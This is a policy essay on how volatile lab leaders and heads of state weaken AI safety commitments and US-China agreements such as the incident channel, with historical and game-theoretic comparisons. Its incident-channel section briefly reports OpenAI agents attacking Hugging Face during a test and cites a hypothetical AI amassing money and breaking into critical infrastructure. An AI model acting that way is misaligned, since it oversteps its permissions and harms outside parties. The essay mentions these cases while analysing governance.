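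Much of the record supports this view. Musk asked for a pause and then built a competitor. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. OpenAI removed its chief executive, took him back, and kept training models throughout. Safety measures also take resources that a lab could use to compete. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, and Liu reports that its shareholders were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Anthropic tries to lead on safety so that others copy it, but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying at the frontier also pushes them to race toward superintelligence.

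However, investors do not always oppose caution. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the waiting period, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They had fallen below their initial price of $83 a week earlier, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. We also cannot tell from the price how shareholders would react to a delay of a year.

Competition therefore predicts fairly well that a lab will keep building more capable AI, but it is less useful for predicting when. Nobody could have inferred from it that Anthropic would postpone a training run in November or defy the Pentagon in February. Those details matter to a government watching for a red line, because it could mistake a postponed run for a secret one. If the skeptic is right, the labs are predictable in an unfortunate way, since rivals would have to assume that each lab is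 committed to racing, whatever its leader promised.

### Making lab heads easier to predict

Many labs have published if-then commitments, promising that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, they will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Outsiders can use these commitments to predict what a leader they don't know will do, and the commitments sometimes work. Liu reports that OpenAI slowed down in August partly because its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own rules. But a company can rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did in February. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so predicting what OpenAI will do also requires predicting what its least careful competitor will do.

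Outside auditors can uncover what a lab is hiding and report that its head has broken a promise, but they have no power to enforce the promise. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Such evaluators could tell whether a lab had paused for safety or because a training run had failed. At present, though, they work inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative there.

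Boards do have power, at least on paper. The best kind of board would block reckless decisions and let cautious ones through, as the selective subordinates in the Cold War examples did, but voting rules cannot easily distinguish between the two. In August 2026 the Chinese outlet Yicai, for which Liu writes, reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra voting power before its stock market listing. This would protect a founder who wanted to slow down from impatient investors, but it would equally protect one who wanted to speed up.

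A law could bind a lab's next leader as well as its current one. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help improve its successors. He would let the government block dangerous training and releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Constantin reports that he also wants an antitrust waiver, because some agreements between competitors to slow down might otherwise be illegal. Legislation has largely stalled so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Democratic Congress that takes office in January could pass a bill, but that the White House might not welcome it.

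These powers would move some decisions from a lab head to officials who may be no easier to predict. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block training but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still immature. After the events of February and June, a lab might reasonably fear that officials would use such a power to retaliate for past disputes. A fixed waiting period would make that harder, since a lab can plan around 60 days whoever is in office. However, Amodei's version would also let an agency extend the period substantially.

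## Agreements that must survive unpredictable leaders

An American waiting period would not slow any lab in China. Slowing labs in both countries would take an agreement between their governments, which either leader could abandon. Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still certifying Iran's compliance. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing took a much smaller first step, agreeing to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents.

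### What volatility does to a bargain

A promise that may not last is worth less to the other side, so that side offers less in return. It also needs to find out sooner if its partner cheats.

Suppose that two governments agree to pause their riskiest training runs, and that the pause is worth B a month to each. If one secretly resumes, the other loses L a month until it finds out, d months later, and the agreement ends. If the chance of such a breach is h each month, the pause lasts 1/h months on average, so joining is worthwhile only if

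B/h > d × L

The table assumes that L is five times as large as B.

| Chance of a breach each month | Longest acceptable delay in detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10 months |
| 5% | 4 months |
| 10% | 2 months |
| 20% | 1 month |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a lab that kept working in secret for even two months could increase the length of the tasks its models can handle by almost half.

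Faster detection helps only against secret cheating. Trump left the Iran deal openly, and no inspector could have stopped him. A government can protect itself against another party's open exit by making concessions it can reverse. For example, it can agree to pause a training run, which it could restart within weeks, rather than share a technique it can't take back.

Volatility also gives both sides a reason to put off signing. Suppose a deal on today's terms is worth 4 to Beijing. If Beijing waits a quarter, there is a 25 percent chance that Washington will offer terms worth 12 and a 25 percent chance that it will withdraw the offer. Waiting is worth 5 on average, or 4.5 if the delay reduces that value by 0.5, so Beijing waits. If a steadier president lowered each of those chances to 5 percent, waiting would be worth only 3.7 after the same reduction, and Beijing would sign. Volatility favors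 waiting here because Beijing would lose only 4 from a bad swing but would gain 8 from a good one. Washington can reason the same way about Beijing.

But a leader who can get unusually good terms today and expects the next president to be tougher should sign quickly and try to make the agreement hard to undo. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), thinks Xi wants to lock in a favorable truce that will last "beyond Trump".

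### Deals that a steadier leader might not make

Contradicting themselves hurts most leaders politically, because allies and voters remember their earlier statements. A leader whose supporters follow him rather than his positions can accept an agreement he rejected the day before. On September 24, 2026, Trump said he expected no AI guardrails from his summit with Xi and wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel the next night.

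Americans could trust Nixon not to give too much away when he visited China in 1972 because he had been a fierce anticommunist for 25 years. His visit is the usual example of a surprising leader making a deal that others could not, but that trust came from a consistent record, which a volatile leader does not have.

A leader who is free to sign an agreement is also free to leave it. Suppose a steady president has a 10 percent chance of signing a deal that would last ten years, while a volatile one has a 50 percent chance of signing a deal that would last one year. On average, the steady president produces one year of agreement and the volatile one produces half a year. The volatile president does better if most of the benefit comes early, or if he sets up something that his successors will keep, such as a staffed hotline.

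### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. The last one had taken place two years earlier, under Biden. There was talk of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web reported that the governments had not publicly agreed what these would cover or signed a text. The leaders also endorsed "strategic stability", though CFR noted that the two governments define the phrase differently. The new Board of Trade seemed unlikely to cover AI or advanced chips.

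Before the September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as part of consultations on trade. Including them in trade consultations may have made them easier to arrange, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt them.

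The two governments then described the result differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's readout of the leaders' meeting was vaguer. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes it as stating that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel in statements that Saturday. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

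The U.S. and Chinese governments did not settle on a name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese statements still call it AI. The difference might be harmless, but if anyone took the words literally, a channel for "SI incidents" could cover far fewer events than one for AI incidents.

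On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

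That meeting took place on November 19, three days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The American account comes mainly from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

| Subject | American account | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders want at least a minimum | Not mentioned |
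| Human control | Bessent: both leaders agreed on it for military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Bessent, before the meeting: it would advance the dialogue | Not mentioned |
| What comes next | Another summit in Miami in December | An "action plan" for relations in general |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says he was opposing global rules that could constrain the technology.

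Trump's two statements are compatible if he accepts limits on how armed forces use AI but rejects limits on how companies develop it. Bessent's account supports this reading, since the only guardrail he described was military. But his descriptions of it varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. Xinhua says that both sides agreed on the action plan, but it presents human control as something Xi called for. The safest conclusion is that the leaders agreed on a principle for military AI and accepted no limit on training or releasing models.

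It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session, and neither shows that experts compared testing methods, which Bessent had expected them to do. If officials did meet, the governments could easily have announced the date and participants, which would have shown that the dialogue can keep to a schedule.

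### What the incident channel lacks

Lonergan points out that neither the channel nor the dialogue has any means of enforcement or verification. The channel also has no published definition of an incident. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

Existing links would not fill the gap. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations written before the September agreement, finds that the presidential hotline and the Defense Telephone Link are too slow and lack adequate expertise, protocols and resilience. The general who answers a military telephone may not understand a report of stolen model weights, and an AI-enabled cyberattack could take down the network that carries the call. The new channel would need technically trained staff on duty at all hours, and neither government has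 announced any.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives two examples of how officials might use such a channel. In one, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that whatever the system does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI from a lab in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to respond together.

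In the second example, the lab would probably know first, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test rather than a government operation. A channel between governments helps only after the company has noticed the problem and told its own government, and a company that fears punishment or bad publicity may delay. The other government also needs a reason to believe the report, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident.

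### The hotline and the rules at sea

Lonergan compares the September agreement to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and reduced the risk of accidental escalation without changing the balance of power. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the agreement as arms control. She expects the history of the Cold War measures to be informative, though today's rivalry and the nature of AI raise new difficulties.

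The hotline between Washington and Moscow was the best-known of these measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. Negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963, and the link opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators could work from an exact text and no leader had to answer on the spot. The main cable, which a Finnish farmer once cut with his plow, ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup.

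The superpowers first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Watch, a military journal, notes that the United States used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have seen as hostile. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that an American carrier was sending planes to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the planes and check the message against what they saw.

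The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American carrier in 1968. The agreement barred captains from interfering with the other navy's formations and from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at its ships. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance, and pilots were not to perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each navy was to announce dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and reviewed the agreement every year.

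The agreement worked well partly because presidents had little to do with it. It limited no weapons, so neither navy lost anything by keeping it, and admirals who met every year could settle complaints among themselves. These annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement did not end every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

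The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, gives three reasons why such agreements may not transfer to China. The American and Soviet governments made them while relations were improving, their forces were roughly equal and met all over the world, and both wanted to save money. The United States and China have unequal nuclear arsenals, their dangerous encounters happen mostly near China, and neither seems eager to spend less. Relations improved during 2026, which weakens the first reason a little. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington will test that improvement.

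Technology can also change in ways an agreement doesn't cover. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. This would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. An agreement on AI incidents would become outdated much faster than one written for ships. AI incidents would also be harder to observe, because an official in Beijing can't see into a data center in Texas the way a captain can see a ship that comes too close.

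China and the United States announced a crisis telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on one between their defense ministries in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. But these links help only if both sides answer. After American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### General Milley's calls to Beijing

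General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Trump's first term, twice called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to tell him that the United States was not about to attack.

The first call was on October 30, 2020, four days before the presidential election. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack. In their 2021 book *Peril*, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that he promised Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." The second call was on January 8, 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Milley told Li everything was steady, although democracy could be "sloppy" sometimes.

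Milley's testimony made the calls sound more ordinary than when many people first heard of them as a general's secret diplomacy against his president. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second. He said that the defense secretary had directed him to make the first, and that the Chinese had asked on December 31, before the riot, for the second. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary in January, denied having authorized the second call.

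The strongest objection is to Milley's promise to warn Li. A general who promises to warn a rival of an attack is offering to give up his own country's advantage of surprise, and only elected leaders should be able to do that. If Li believed him, the promise might also have weakened deterrence, since China could have lowered its guard until it received a warning. Trump called Milley's conduct treason and said he had never considered attacking China. If Trump was telling the truth about his intentions, Milley described them correctly, but he may still have lacked the authority to make the promise.

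It is also unclear how much Li should have believed Milley. Suppose Li saw a 10 percent chance of an attack, and thought America would send such a message 90 percent of the time if it were peaceful and 50 percent of the time if it were preparing to attack and wanted to put China off its guard. The call should then have lowered his estimate only to about 6 percent. Li had known Milley for five years, so he may have thought Milley less likely to deceive him than these numbers assume. But the call could also have alarmed him, because a general who feels the need to say his government is steady is admitting that others may doubt it.

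Officials will find it harder to make such calls again. In January 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered an inquiry into his conduct. A future chairman who wants to reassure a frightened rival will know that calling may end his career or require the president's permission. An official channel with agreed wording would carry less personal risk for those who use it and leave them less room to promise too much.

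### Is restraint still rational if one leader may not be?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this only if each government trusts the other to hold back or thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough to justify pausing alone.

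The invented payoffs used earlier for two governments deciding whether to race can show how likely a government can think its rival is to race and still do better by holding back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a government that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone would get a government 3, it should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in three. If racing alone were worth 3.8, the limit would fall to about one in 11.

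Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore still holds for a government that faces a somewhat erratic rival and has little wish to dominate. It fails for a government that only slightly prefers mutual restraint to winning. Better arguments will not help that government much, because it already accepts the reasoning and doubts only that its rival will follow it.

An agreement can change a government's payoff for holding back while its rival races. If early warning or a shared stock of safety research raised that payoff from 0 to 1, the government in the main example could tolerate a 50 percent chance that its rival would race. If the payoff rose to 1.5, the government could tolerate a 67 percent chance. An agreement designed for unpredictable leaders should therefore try to protect governments that comply, as well as punish violations.

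A volatile leader who ignores game theory may act aggressively, but may also hold back for reasons such as a frightening briefing or the wish for a successful summit. The other side cannot safely base its plans on that restraint, because the leader could change course.

### Designs that depend less on leaders

**Small reciprocal steps** limit what a government can lose if its partner quits after receiving a concession. Suppose each side will eventually give up something worth 100, each step takes three months, and there is a 10 percent chance during each step that one side quits.

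| Number of steps | Most a side can lose at once | Time needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 months | 90% |
| 4 | 25 | 1 year | 66% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 years | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 5 years | 12% |

Small steps are safer but slow, which is a weakness when AI capability doubles several times a year. George Chen of The Asia Group, whom Ng quotes on trade, thinks both governments may want to build trust by starting with something easy. That makes sense for soybean trade, but in AI the easy steps could use up the time available for the hard ones.

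Leaders can act quickly when they skip negotiation. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, so the United States could never confirm that Russia had done everything it promised.

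**Automatic notification** lets governments warn each other without waiting for a leader to decide to call. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. When Vladimir Putin suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, Russia said it would keep sending these notices. AI incidents are harder to define than missile launches and easier to hide, since satellites would detect an unannounced launch. Duty officers would need a list of events to report, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI agent attacking foreign infrastructure, and each government would need a law requiring labs to report these events to it. Even then, a government might stay silent about an incident that revealed a weakness its rival could exploit.

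**Technical verification** could rely on chip counts, power meters or devices that record what a data center's chips are doing. It would shorten the delay in the formula above more than any of the other designs. It also requires the most trust at the start, because an inspector who can check a training run may learn how to copy it. The count could miss better algorithms and hidden computers, as Arnold's objections to monitoring suggest. A leader can also end verification openly, as Putin did when he suspended New START, which stopped the treaty's data exchanges and ended any prospect that inspections would resume.

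**Working-level channels** keep the same people talking while leaders come and go. Brookings (2025) describes a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security that held 11 rounds over more than five years, under two American administrations. The participants noticed early that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote a glossary. It might help the officials now deciding what counts as an "SI incident". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing official dialogue modeled on the two countries' 1998 maritime safety agreement. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, similarly argue for making talks routine before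 a crisis.

Experts outside government cannot commit their governments to anything, and officials can do so only while their leaders allow it. China cut off direct military dialogue with the United States in 2022, when the two sides most needed it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more "durable and institutionalized". An institution is only partly durable if either leader can close it with one order, although closing it would at least be a visible warning.

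**Legislation** is the hardest of these for an American president to reverse. Congress could require labs to report incidents, fund the staff of a channel and require the executive branch to use it. It has tried to constrain presidents in foreign policy before, with a 2023 law that bars them from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. But a president can veto a bill or enforce it halfheartedly, and courts are reluctant to supervise diplomacy. Congress can also be volatile itself, since the one that takes office in January seems ready to tighten chip controls whatever Trump has told Xi. China's legislature does not overrule Xi, so while a statute could make American promises more believable to Beijing, Americans would still have to rely on Xi's interest in keeping his.
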